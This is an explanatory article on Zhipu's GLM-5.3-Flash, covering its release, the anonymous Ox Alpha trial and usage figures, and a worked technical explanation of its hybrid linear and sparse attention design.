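# GLM-5.3-Flash: Zhipu's open multimodal model and its service on Chinese-made chips

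## Zhipu, the GLM-5 series and the terms needed

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. It also accepts images and video but answers only in text. The Beijing company Zhipu released the trained model on 26 August 2026 for anyone to download under the MIT license, a software license that allows commercial use, and opened its own paid service for it the same day.

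Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum (02513) GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reproduces Zhipu's launch statement ("Smart Spectrum" is a machine translation of the company's name). Three claims in it drew attention:

- The model is about as able as Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic. The statement rests this on a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.
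- It costs about a tenth as much as GLM-5.3, the larger text-only model that Zhipu had launched twelve days earlier.
- Chinese-made chips handled all of its traffic during an anonymous trial before the release. 晚点LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* put the cluster at more than 100,000 chips.

The chip claim concerns inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It does not cover the training that produced the model.

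### The company

Zhipu began as a spinoff of Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its valuation was $6.7 billion, according to Machine Herald's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5 Becomes the First Frontier Model Trained Entirely on Chinese* (2026), citing CNBC. The company uses the brand Z.ai abroad, and much of the English-language coverage uses only that name.

Zhipu charges for access to its models by the amount of text processed, and it sells programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* reports more than 242,000 paying developers on that plan in April 2026. It also reports that revenue rose 131.9% in 2025 to 724 million yuan ($106 million), while the net loss was 4.72 billion yuan, about six and a half times revenue. CnTechPost attributes the widening loss to research and development. The 2025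 accounts end before the first GLM-5 model came out, so they don't show what the series earns.

Zhipu raised its prices during the first half of 2026, so offering GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the usual rate is something of a change in its pricing. Giving models away has not put investors off. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that the company's shares jumped in June when it released that model.

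### How a model of this kind works

Software splits text into pieces called **tokens** before a language model processes it. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. For example, "unhelpfulness" might become "un", "help", "ful" and "ness". The model also writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before picking the next.

**Parameters** are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A straight line fitted to a scatter of points, *y = ax + b*, has two, *a* and *b*. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, spread over a stack of layers that process each token one after another. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of material, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, partly through worked examples and partly through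 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

A **mixture of experts** splits part of a layer into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In the simplest design, by contrast, every token passes through every parameter. If the router picks two of a layer's eight experts, all eight must still be in memory, but the experts' arithmetic falls to a quarter of what running all eight would take. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters on any one token, about one in eighteen, and these are called its active parameters. Their number mostly determines how much computing a token takes. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter, which gives roughly 36 billion operations per token, excluding attention. The operator still has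 to buy enough memory for all 320 billion parameters.

**Attention** is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens to interpret the current one. Each earlier token *i* has a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, both lists of numbers, and the current token has a query *q*. The model multiplies *q* with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values, *Σ wᵢvᵢ*. In the sentence "Lena put the cup on the shelf and it broke", the weights at "it" might be 0.7 for "cup", 0.2 for "shelf" and 0.1 for "Lena", so the sum would consist mostly of information about the cup.

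Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n²/2* comparisons. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Much of the engineering in GLM-5.3-Flash is meant to avoid making that many comparisons on long texts.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model can store them in a **KV cache**. To process token 1,001, the model computes one new query, key and value, and reads the thousand stored key-value pairs from memory instead of recomputing them. This saves arithmetic but uses more memory. With ordinary attention, a text twice as long needs a cache twice as large.

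The **context window** is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can process at once. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, or several long novels.

Answering a request has two phases, **prefill and decode**. If a user asks for a 200-token summary of a 10,000-token report, the model processes the report's 10,000 tokens together during prefill and fills the KV cache. During decode it writes the summary in 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. Prefill is limited mostly by how fast the chip does arithmetic, while decode is limited mostly by memory speed, because every step has to fetch the active parameters and the cache again, often to produce a single token per user.

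**Quantization** means storing and computing numbers with fewer bits, so that 0.7312 might become 0.73. GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and 320 gigabytes at 8 bits. The chip also has less data to fetch at each decode step, but rounding introduces errors that may affect the answers.

"Weights" is another word for parameters, and a model has **open weights** when its maker publishes them for download. A hospital could run GLM-5.3-Flash on its own machines without sending patient records to Zhipu, and Zhipu could not take back the hospital's copy. Companies and newspapers often call such a model "open source", even when its training data is private. Claude Opus 4.8 is closed, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic has not disclosed even its parameter count.

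### The series from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

Most of the changes in this table come from *New Released*, Zhipu's dated list of its releases. "B" stands for billion.

| Model | Launch | Parameters (active) | License or weights | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355B (32B) | MIT | Design for coding and agent work |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744B (40B) | MIT | Double the size; sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens |
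| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | about as GLM-5 | MIT | Single runs of up to eight hours |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | about as GLM-5 | MIT | Context window of 1 million tokens |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about as GLM-5 | Weights held back at launch | More post-training; coding and security skills |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 320B (18B) | MIT | New base model; image and video input |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | about 750B | Weights promised | Layers that run repeatedly; image input |

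Zhipu's list dates some of these models a few days later than the press does. For example, it dates GLM-5.3 to 18 August, while 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reported the launch on 14 August. The parameter counts also vary slightly. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 744 billion for GLM-5, TechDefused gives 754 billion for GLM-5.1, and 吕 gives 753 billion for GLM-5.3. The differences are too small to matter here.

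The underlying network changed little between February and mid-August. SemiAnalysis describes GLM-5.1 as a point release on GLM-5's architecture. GLM-5.2 changed some of the design and brought the longer context window. GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, and Zhipu attributed all of its gains to post-training, as TechNode reported.

GLM-5.3-Flash breaks with this. It is a new base model, but its name is misleading. In January Zhipu released GLM-4.7-Flash as the light, free-tier version of GLM-4.7, so a reader could easily take the new model for a cut-down GLM-5.3. LatePost contrasts it with other small models of its generation, which companies often make by distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Zhipu's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes a different architecture, with 45 layers and a mix of two kinds of attention that is new to the series, and a pre-training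 corpus of 30 trillion tokens that includes images. It also compares the new base model with GLM-5's on a set of tests. Anyone can check the architecture by downloading the files and counting the layers, but they cannot tell from the files whether Zhipu also used answers from GLM-5.3 in training.

Zhipu calls GLM-5.3-Flash the first "native" multimodal model of the GLM-5 series, meaning it was designed to handle images as well as text. The claim to be first depends on the word "native", since CnTechPost lists GLM-5V-Turbo, a model for visual programming, as early as April.

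Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-FlashX, a faster version of GLM-5.3-Flash, on 18 September. According to 凤凰网's *智谱GLM-5.3-FlashX模型上线* (2026), it generates up to 200 tokens a second, and Zhipu presented it as a response to growing demand.

GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November, first for Coding Plan subscribers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that Zhipu had not yet published a parameter count or test results. The model's new feature is the Loop Transformer. 罗 (2026) explained in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* that it runs a group of layers with shared weights several times, so the model processes each token more deeply without needing more parameters. Zhipu says this lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. It also warned that the model easily slips into very long reasoning, but found that the extra reasoning kept improving the results.

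Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 in November, but programmers could not call it from their own software until Zhipu had finished a safety evaluation. Zhipu opened that access on 2 December at the previous model's price, IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). At launch, Zhipu said only that it planned to release the weights "responsibly".

The next flagship, GLM-5.5, should have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the present base. Its launch date is unclear. On 23 November, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that Zhipu's management expected to launch it in December. Three days later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited anonymous sources who said that Zhipu had planned to launch it in November and missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on the safeguards American companies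 now use to stop others from distilling their models, and thought that new US limits on renting advanced chips abroad could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

### Where Claude Opus 4.8 stood

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) noted that it still trailed Mythos, another Anthropic model, which the company had not yet released widely. Opus 4.8 topped the Artificial Analysis index for about a week, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it.

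Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, on 24 July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model more than doubled Opus 4.8's result on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes software engineering, at a lower cost per task. Zhipu announced that it had drawn level with Opus 4.8 in late August, a month after Anthropic had replaced that model. According to UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3-Flash tenth in the world at the time and third among models with open weights. That is a strong position for a cheap model, but some way behind the leaders. LatePost describes the Chinese releases of that summer as a race to approach America's second tier of closed models.

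Zhipu made its comparisons with Opus 4.8 in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the new model does most work about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. By December 2026, the model Zhipu had tied with was two Opus releases behind the latest.

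## The anonymous trial under the name Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, six days before Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on two services for programmers, OpenRouter and OpenCode. OpenRouter passes requests to models from many companies. OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent, a program that works through a programming task by repeatedly calling a language model. Neither service named the model's maker. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the listing users saw during the trial, described it as a "stealth model" from a provider "who has chosen to remain anonymous".

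According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), OpenCode promised a free week of Ox Alpha with a "near-unlimited" quota and told users that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's free period was shorter, and it emailed users that free access would run through 24 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

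The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in its test of GLM-5.3-Flash that Ox Alpha topped OpenRouter's usage ranking on its first day and broke the record for tokens used in a single day. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive". tbreak noted that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, so Collison had an interest in the platform's success.

Early test scores also attracted interest. The developer Ben Davis ran ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Ox Alpha scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few for a reliable result. On the full set, Ox Alpha scored roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at a mid setting, which had scored 52% on the ten tasks.

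### The guesses about its maker

Zhipu was an early suspect because it had tested a model anonymously before. In February, a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and turned out to be an early version of GLM-5. LatePost connects the name with the Year of the Horse, which was about to begin.

Technical evidence also linked Ox Alpha to Zhipu. A developer known as unclecode had built modelprint, a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares its responses with those of known models. Four of the probes test the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Labs use different tokenizers, so the same paragraph might come to 212 tokens with one and 198 with another, which helps narrow down the model's maker. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts. No other lab's best candidate matched more than two of the four. Unclecode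 cautioned that a match shows shared infrastructure but doesn't identify the model, since a lab can serve different models on the same systems.

Other testers read the tokenizer evidence differently. Ox Alpha appeared to use cl100k_base, a token vocabulary from OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that this moved speculation away from China and towards MAI 2, an unreleased Microsoft model. The researcher Robert Lukoszko also found a match with Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese labs. Ruling them out was a mistake. Resemblance to cl100k_base is weak evidence of a model's origin, because OpenAI has published the vocabulary and any lab can build on it.

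Xiaomi and DeepSeek were also suggested as the developer. A Google researcher hinted that Ox Alpha might be a new Gemini model, but other users doubted and mocked the idea. According to 智东西, many people rejected the Zhipu theory because they thought Zhipu didn't have the computing power to serve so much traffic.

Zhipu claimed the model on the evening of 26 August in a post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, which describes it as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha". OpenRouter, which knew where it had been sending the requests, then corroborated the claim by changing its listing to name Zhipu as the developer and operator.

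### How much people used it

The published totals differ, mostly because they cover different platforms and periods.

OpenRouter's own count is the most precise. Yicai Global reported that Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens there in the seven days to 25 August, twice the 11.6 trillion processed by the runner-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Ox Alpha was available for only six of those days, so it averaged nearly 4 trillion a day.

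LatePost reported usage of more than 50 trillion tokens in five days on third-party platforms including OpenRouter. The financial outlet Caixin reported more than 60 trillion for OpenRouter and OpenCode together, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article on China.org.cn. Caixin's figure probably extends closer to the end of the trial, since one more day at LatePost's rate of about 10 trillion tokens a day would bring the total to 60 trillion, but the article gives no exact dates.

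If LatePost's total is right, roughly 27 trillion tokens went through platforms other than OpenRouter, presumably most of them through OpenCode. This usage is harder to check than OpenRouter's, which appears in a public ranking. Zhipu reported only "tens of trillions" of tokens over the week and records on both platforms.

Even by the higher totals, users used 10 trillion tokens a day, about a tenth of the advertised capacity of 100 trillion, so the trial did not show whether Zhipu could have served the rest.

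### What a token count measures

The model wrote only a small part of the sixty trillion tokens. *Model Data*, OpenCode's public usage statistics, counts input, output, reasoning and cached tokens for each request, and an agent sends the same input many times.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent's instructions and the relevant files come to 20,000 tokens. At each step the model reads everything so far and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the agent appends the result to the conversation. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the second request contains 22,000 tokens, the third 24,000, and so on. In general, a task of *n* steps that starts with *p* tokens and grows by *d* tokens per step sends

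*np + d · n(n − 1)/2*

input tokens. For 40 steps this gives 800,000 + 1,560,000, or about 2.4 million. Yet the last and longest request holds only 98,000 tokens, and it contains everything the agent sent before. The count is therefore about 24 times as large as the text. It also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps once a task gets long, so an agent that takes a roundabout route to the same fix adds far more to the ranking than an efficient one.

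The trial's figures are consistent with heavy use by agents. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reports more than 340 million requests on OpenRouter in one week. Dividing 23.2 trillion tokens by 340 million requests gives about 68,000 tokens per request, or some 50,000 English words. Few people type prompts that long, but an agent in the middle of a task easily reaches that length, and the example above averages 59,000 tokens per request.

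Output is a small share of such traffic. Artificial Analysis's page on GLM-5.3-Flash reports that its own tests, some of which also involve agents, used 9.74 billion input tokens and produced 124 million output tokens, or about 79 input tokens for each output token.

Most of the input also takes little compute to process. If a request begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the stored KV cache and compute only the new part. In the example, the cache covers about 96% of the input. OpenCode's *big-pickle*, a page of statistics on another free model, gives a cache share of 95% and an average of 2.2 million tokens per session. These numbers come from a development copy of OpenCode's site, so they are only a rough guide. If Ox Alpha's traffic was similar, the model processed little more than 1 trillion of OpenRouter's 23.2 trillion tokens from scratch.

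Ox Alpha's twofold lead still shows heavy use, because DeepSeek's model was also popular with agents and OpenRouter counted its tokens too. But as Yicai Global pointed out, the figures don't show how many people used Ox Alpha, how often it succeeded or how much money it earned.

### The effect of a free price

Ox Alpha was free during the trial, which some of the commentary overlooked. People will give a free model tasks that they wouldn't pay for, or let an agent run all night on the off chance that it finds something. In the China.org.cn article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, argued that developers had backed the model with a real volume of paid use without knowing who made it. Tian was wrong that the use was paid, but right that Zhipu's name played no part for most of them.

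OpenCode's users seem sensitive to price. In August, DeepSeek raised the output price of V4 Flash from 2 to 4.5 yuan per million tokens, and LatePost reports that the model's use on OpenCode then fell by half. Going from free to paid is a different kind of change, but it should also reduce demand.

Later rankings suggest that usage fell after the free trial. In late October, two months after the trial, OpenCode ranked GLM-5.3-Flash third by recent volume among a group of comparable models, with 8.6 trillion tokens, behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 115 trillion and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash with 37 trillion. During the trial, traffic outside OpenRouter was about 5 trillion tokens a day. The size of the drop depends on the period the ranking covers. If it covers one week, the daily rate had fallen to 1.2 trillion, less than a quarter of the trial rate. If it covers two months, the period OpenCode uses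 elsewhere on its site, the daily rate had fallen to about 0.14 trillion, or 3% of the trial rate.

Price can't explain all of the drop. By October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had released newer models, and programmers could use GLM-5.3-Flash through Zhipu's own service or other hosts, where OpenCode may not record the traffic. OpenCode's autumn table of daily users in *Model Data* still lists the model among the first three, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Third place in a crowded market is respectable for a paid model, but usage during the free week was a poor predictor of its later volume.

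### What users gave in return

Access was free, but OpenRouter told users that the provider would keep their prompts and the model's answers. It also said the provider would not use them for training. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenCode advertised zero retention for the same model, from a provider it did not name. Both statements could be true if Zhipu handled data from the two services differently, but users had no way to check.

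OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models are broader than its notice for Ox Alpha. Under the 14 September version of OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), users get free access "in consideration for" their content. The maker may train on that content only if the model's listing announces it, which Ox Alpha's did not. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled code and forbids the maker to identify them. It also warns that any personal data in a prompt goes to the maker, and it prohibits users from submitting health or financial information. This version came about three weeks after the trial, so the August wording may have differed.

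That prohibition is hard to follow when using a coding agent. The agent decides which files to open and sends their contents along with the prompt, so a password or a customer list can leave the company without anyone typing it.

Some companies could not judge the trial's data terms without knowing who made the model, though The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* called the terms a more useful detail than the maker's identity. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The department wrote in the rule that the listed companies advance China's military modernization through AI research. A firm with a policy against sending source code to companies on the list could not apply it during the trial, because it didn't know who was receiving the code.

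Zhipu ran the trial to collect feedback from real users, according to 智东西. Anonymity helps because people judge the answers without knowing the brand. Zhipu could use the stored prompts to find where the model fails on real projects, which are messier than most tests. The company told Yicai Global that the trial was also its first attempt to run a cluster of Chinese-made chips under large-scale traffic. The inflated demand helped with that test, since a free model could fill the cluster within days.

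## How the model's attention handles a million tokens

GLM-5.3-Flash accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. With ordinary attention, a text that long would need more memory than the model itself. The base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 gives a sense of the scale. SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers with 64 attention heads each. A head is a separate run of the attention step with its own queries, keys and values, so one head might follow grammar while another keeps track of names. Each key and each value in that model has 256 numbers. If the model stored all of them at two bytes per number, every token would add

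*78 layers × 64 heads × (256 + 256) numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 5.1 megabytes*

to the KV cache. A million tokens would then fill 5.1 terabytes for a single user, about eight times the space that all of GLM-5.3-Flash's parameters need. The arithmetic is just as bad, since the last token of the million needs a million comparisons in every head of every layer.

In *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), the MiniCPM team, a Chinese group that builds small models, describes the weaknesses of two common ways to handle long inputs. Sparse attention saves arithmetic by reading only a few earlier tokens for each new one, but it has to keep every token in memory because any of them might matter later. Linear attention saves both arithmetic and memory by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but the summary loses information.

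GLM-5.3-Flash uses both linear and sparse attention. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Raschka counts 34 linear-attention layers and 11 sparse-attention layers among the model's 45, a ratio of about three to one.

| | Linear attention (34 layers) | Sparse attention (11 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for the earlier text | One table of numbers per head, always the same size | One compressed list of numbers per token, plus one search key per four tokens |
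| Read for each new token | The whole table | All the search keys, then about 2,048 of the compressed lists |
| Main weakness | Blurs exact details | Can miss a token that matters |

### The running state in the linear layers

The linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a design from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) introduced KDA.

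It helps to start with the simplest form of linear attention, which uses the scores *q·kᵢ* themselves as weights, without making them add up to 1. The output is then just

*Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀ q*

Here *kᵢvᵢᵀ* is the table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. The sum in brackets on the right-hand side doesn't involve the query, so the model can add each token's table to a running total *S*, discard the token's key and value, and multiply *S* by the query whenever it needs an output. *S* stays the same size, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation or memory than processing the tenth.

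The trouble is that this version only ever adds. If a story puts the cat in the kitchen and later in the garden, a query about the cat returns a blend of the two. KDA therefore erases before it writes. jianyuh (2025), in a reading note on the Kimi paper, gives the rule as

*Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ*

- *Sₜ₋₁* and *Sₜ* are the state before and after token *t*. The state has one row for each number in a key and one column for each number in a value.
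- *kₜ* and *vₜ* are the current token's key and value. The model scales each key to length 1.
- *αₜ* is a list of retention rates between 0 and 1, one per row. *Diag(αₜ)* multiplies each row of the state by its own rate.
- *βₜ* is the strength of the write, also between 0 and 1.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Subtracting *βₜkₜkₜᵀ* from it removes a share *βₜ* of what the state currently holds under the key *kₜ*.

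The model computes *αₜ* and *βₜ* from the current token, so the text itself determines how much the layer forgets.

Suppose a layer has read about a café. The key for tea is (1, 0), the key for coffee is (0, 1), and each value consists of a price and the number of cups left. (The numbers in a real model have no such tidy meaning.) The state is:

| | Price | Cups left |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 4 | 10 |
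| Coffee | 6 | 8 |

The next token contains new data about tea, which now costs 8 and has 2 cups left. Its key is (1, 0) and its value is (8, 2). In this example, the retention rates are 1 for the tea row and 0.5 for the coffee row, and the write strength is 0.5.

1. The layer applies the retention rates. Tea stays at (4, 10), while coffee drops to (3, 4).
2. It looks up what the state holds for the key (1, 0), which is (4, 10).
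3. It subtracts this from the new value and gets a difference of (4, −8).
4. It adds half of the difference to the tea row, which becomes (6, 6).

With a write strength of 1, the tea row would have become exactly (8, 2), and the old price would be gone.

KDA adds the separate rate for each row. Gated DeltaNet, the design it builds on, has a single rate for the whole state, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. In the example, fading the coffee with Gated DeltaNet would also have faded the tea by the same amount.

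Zhang and colleagues tested KDA on three artificial tasks, using tiny two-layer models. The models had to repeat a string of random tokens backwards, recall the values paired with particular keys, and track 64 stacks as the text added and removed items. KDA was the most accurate of the linear designs as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, an older design that fades its state but doesn't correct individual entries, failed all three tasks. This is good evidence that the erase step matters, though the longest sequence was only a five-hundredth of GLM-5.3-Flash's window.

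The state takes very little memory. In Kimi K3, a much larger Moonshot model with 69 KDA layers, it takes about 54 megabytes per request on each chip, regardless of the text's length, according to the developers of the open-source inference engine SGLang.

### What a fixed-size state loses

The café table has two rows, so it can hold two drinks without mixing them up. Now the text mentions juice. Its key must also have two numbers, say (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both existing keys. Before the table stores a price for juice, a query for that price already returns 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.

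The juice costs 1, so the layer has to correct its answer by −5. At full write strength, it adds 0.6 × (−5) = −3 to the stored price of tea and 0.8 × (−5) = −4 to the stored price of coffee. A query for juice now correctly returns 1. But the stored price of tea has dropped from 6 to 3, and that of coffee from 3 to −1.

Real states are larger. In *Kimi Linear*, keys and values have 128 numbers each, so a head can hold up to 128 entries that don't interfere with one another. Each layer has many heads, and training can lead them to store different things. Still, a million tokens contain far more than the heads can store without interference, and the entries overlap more as the text gets longer. The state may keep the gist of a contract but lose the account number on page 12.

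Hardly anyone builds a large model from linear layers alone, because purely linear models still lag behind ordinary ones at retrieving facts from long texts, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). Recall improves steeply once a model has a few layers of full attention, which can read every earlier token.

Zhang and colleagues chose three linear layers for each full one after comparing several ratios. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On text unlike the training data, perplexity was 5.65 at three to one, 5.66 at one to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. It was 5.77 for a model with no linear layers.

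These differences are small and may not be the ones that matter here. The researchers trained the models on texts of only 4,096 tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* found that the ratio has a large effect on recall but little effect on perplexity, which measures the model's average prediction error. So the Kimi experiment is a reasonable basis for a default ratio of three to one, but it can't show that 11 layers are enough to find information in a million tokens.

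### How the sparse layers compress and select

The 11 sparse layers have to supply the exact details. They combine two ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One makes each stored token smaller, and the other reduces how many stored tokens each layer reads.

**Multi-head latent attention** (MLA) compresses the cache by storing one short list of numbers per token in each layer, the latent vector, instead of separate keys and values for every head. Learned matrices can derive each head's keys and values from this vector. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 stores 512 numbers for the latent vector and 64 more for the token's position. That makes 576 numbers per token and layer, compared with 32,768 for full keys and values, and shrinks the cache for a million tokens from 5.1 terabytes to about 90 gigabytes. The compression works because the keys and values of different heads have a lot in common,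 and training adjusts the matrices to keep the information the heads use.

**DeepSeek Sparse Attention** does the selecting. DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the main attention step, a small network called the indexer gives every earlier token *s* a score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

*I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)*

The indexer has its own heads. Each head *j* has a query *qⱼ* and a weight *wⱼ*, both computed from the current token, and all the heads share one key *kₛ* per earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a head whose query doesn't match a key doesn't change the score.

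Suppose an indexer has two heads, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. If an earlier token's match values for the two heads are 2 and −1, it scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, because negative values count as zero. Another token with values of 1 and 3 scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 and ranks higher.

The layer then runs the main attention step on only the highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek's limit is 2,048 tokens. An article from the news site MarkTechPost, reposted by gmagazine, reports the same limit for GLM-5.3-Flash, along with 32 indexer heads, based on the configuration file that Zhipu published with the weights. At the end of a full window, the main attention step uses one token in 512.

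The layer makes a new selection for every token it processes. When a coding agent writes a call to a function, the selection might include the line that defines the function, and a few tokens later it might include an error message from an hour earlier. Skipped tokens stay in memory because the layer may select them later, so selection doesn't save memory.

An untrained indexer would pick tokens more or less at random, so DeepSeek first trained it for 1,000 steps to imitate full attention, with the rest of the model frozen. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, so that the other parameters could adapt to the smaller set of tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar indexer built by Alibaba's Qwen team. When the team used it straight after the imitation stage, the model's scores on long texts clearly dropped,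 and a brief period of joint training brought them back.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality from its sparse attention. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor. But only 11 layers of GLM-5.3-Flash can look up exact tokens, whereas every layer of DeepSeek's model can.

### Why the sparse layers carry no position encoding

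A plain attention score doesn't depend on the positions of the two tokens, so most models add position information. The usual method, rotary position encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens. GLM-5.2 uses the 64 extra numbers for this.

GLM-5.3-Flash does not use them. gmagazine reports that the configuration file sets their number to zero, and *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, the instructions for running the model from the developers of the inference engine vLLM, also describes the sparse layers as having no position encoding.

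The sparse layers get information about word order from the linear layers. A KDA layer updates its state one token at a time, so the state depends on the order of the tokens. In the café example, reading the old price after the new one would have left a different state. The linear layers' output therefore contains some information about word order, and the sparse layers work on that output.

Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement in Kimi Linear and compared it with a version that had rotary encoding. The two did about equally well on short texts, but the one without rotary encoding did better on long texts. The researchers think that rotary encoding made the full-attention layers too sensitive to nearby word order. Dropping it also makes the context window easier to extend, because engineers don't have to readjust its rotation angles for longer distances.

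The Qwen team also tried leaving out position encoding and decided against it. They saw little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the version without it was much more likely to generate text endlessly. It isn't clear why Moonshot and Zhipu would have avoided this problem, and it may depend on the details of post-training. Anyone who runs GLM-5.3-Flash can check for it by giving the model a few thousand ordinary prompts and counting how many answers hit the length limit.

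### IndexPool and what it could lose

The indexer takes little compute, but it still has to score every earlier token, which adds up over a long text. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that when every layer runs its own indexer, the scoring becomes a significant part of attention's total compute at long context lengths.

Zhipu had already tackled this in GLM-5.2, where one layer makes a selection and the next three reuse it, as Raschka explains. GLM-5.3-Flash uses a different method, IndexPool, which combines the indexer keys of four tokens into one key by a weighted average. This reduces a full window of 1,048,576 keys to 262,144, so the indexer computes a quarter as many scores and stores a quarter as many keys.

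The Qwen team's experiments suggest a reason for the change. In a model that mixes linear and selecting attention layers, three linear layers separate each selecting layer from the next, which may then need quite different tokens. When the Qwen team shared one selection between two selecting layers, accuracy on long texts fell below that of full attention. When they instead averaged keys in groups of four within each layer, accuracy held up, even though this saved three quarters of the indexer's time and sharing saved only half.

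Averaging can make the model miss a relevant token. Suppose a user asks about a city, and the indexer would give the token "Zurich" a score of 8 and its three neighbours 0, so the group averages 2. Another group contains four vaguely related words that would score 3 each, so it averages 3. If the model can select only one group, it picks the second and misses "Zurich".

The weights are there to prevent this. If "Zurich" has a weight of 0.7 and each neighbour 0.1, the group scores 5.6 and easily outranks the others. But the model has to set these weights when it stores the group, before it processes the question. It can learn to give names and numbers more weight than "the" or "of" in most cases, but the user may ask about a word that received a low weight.

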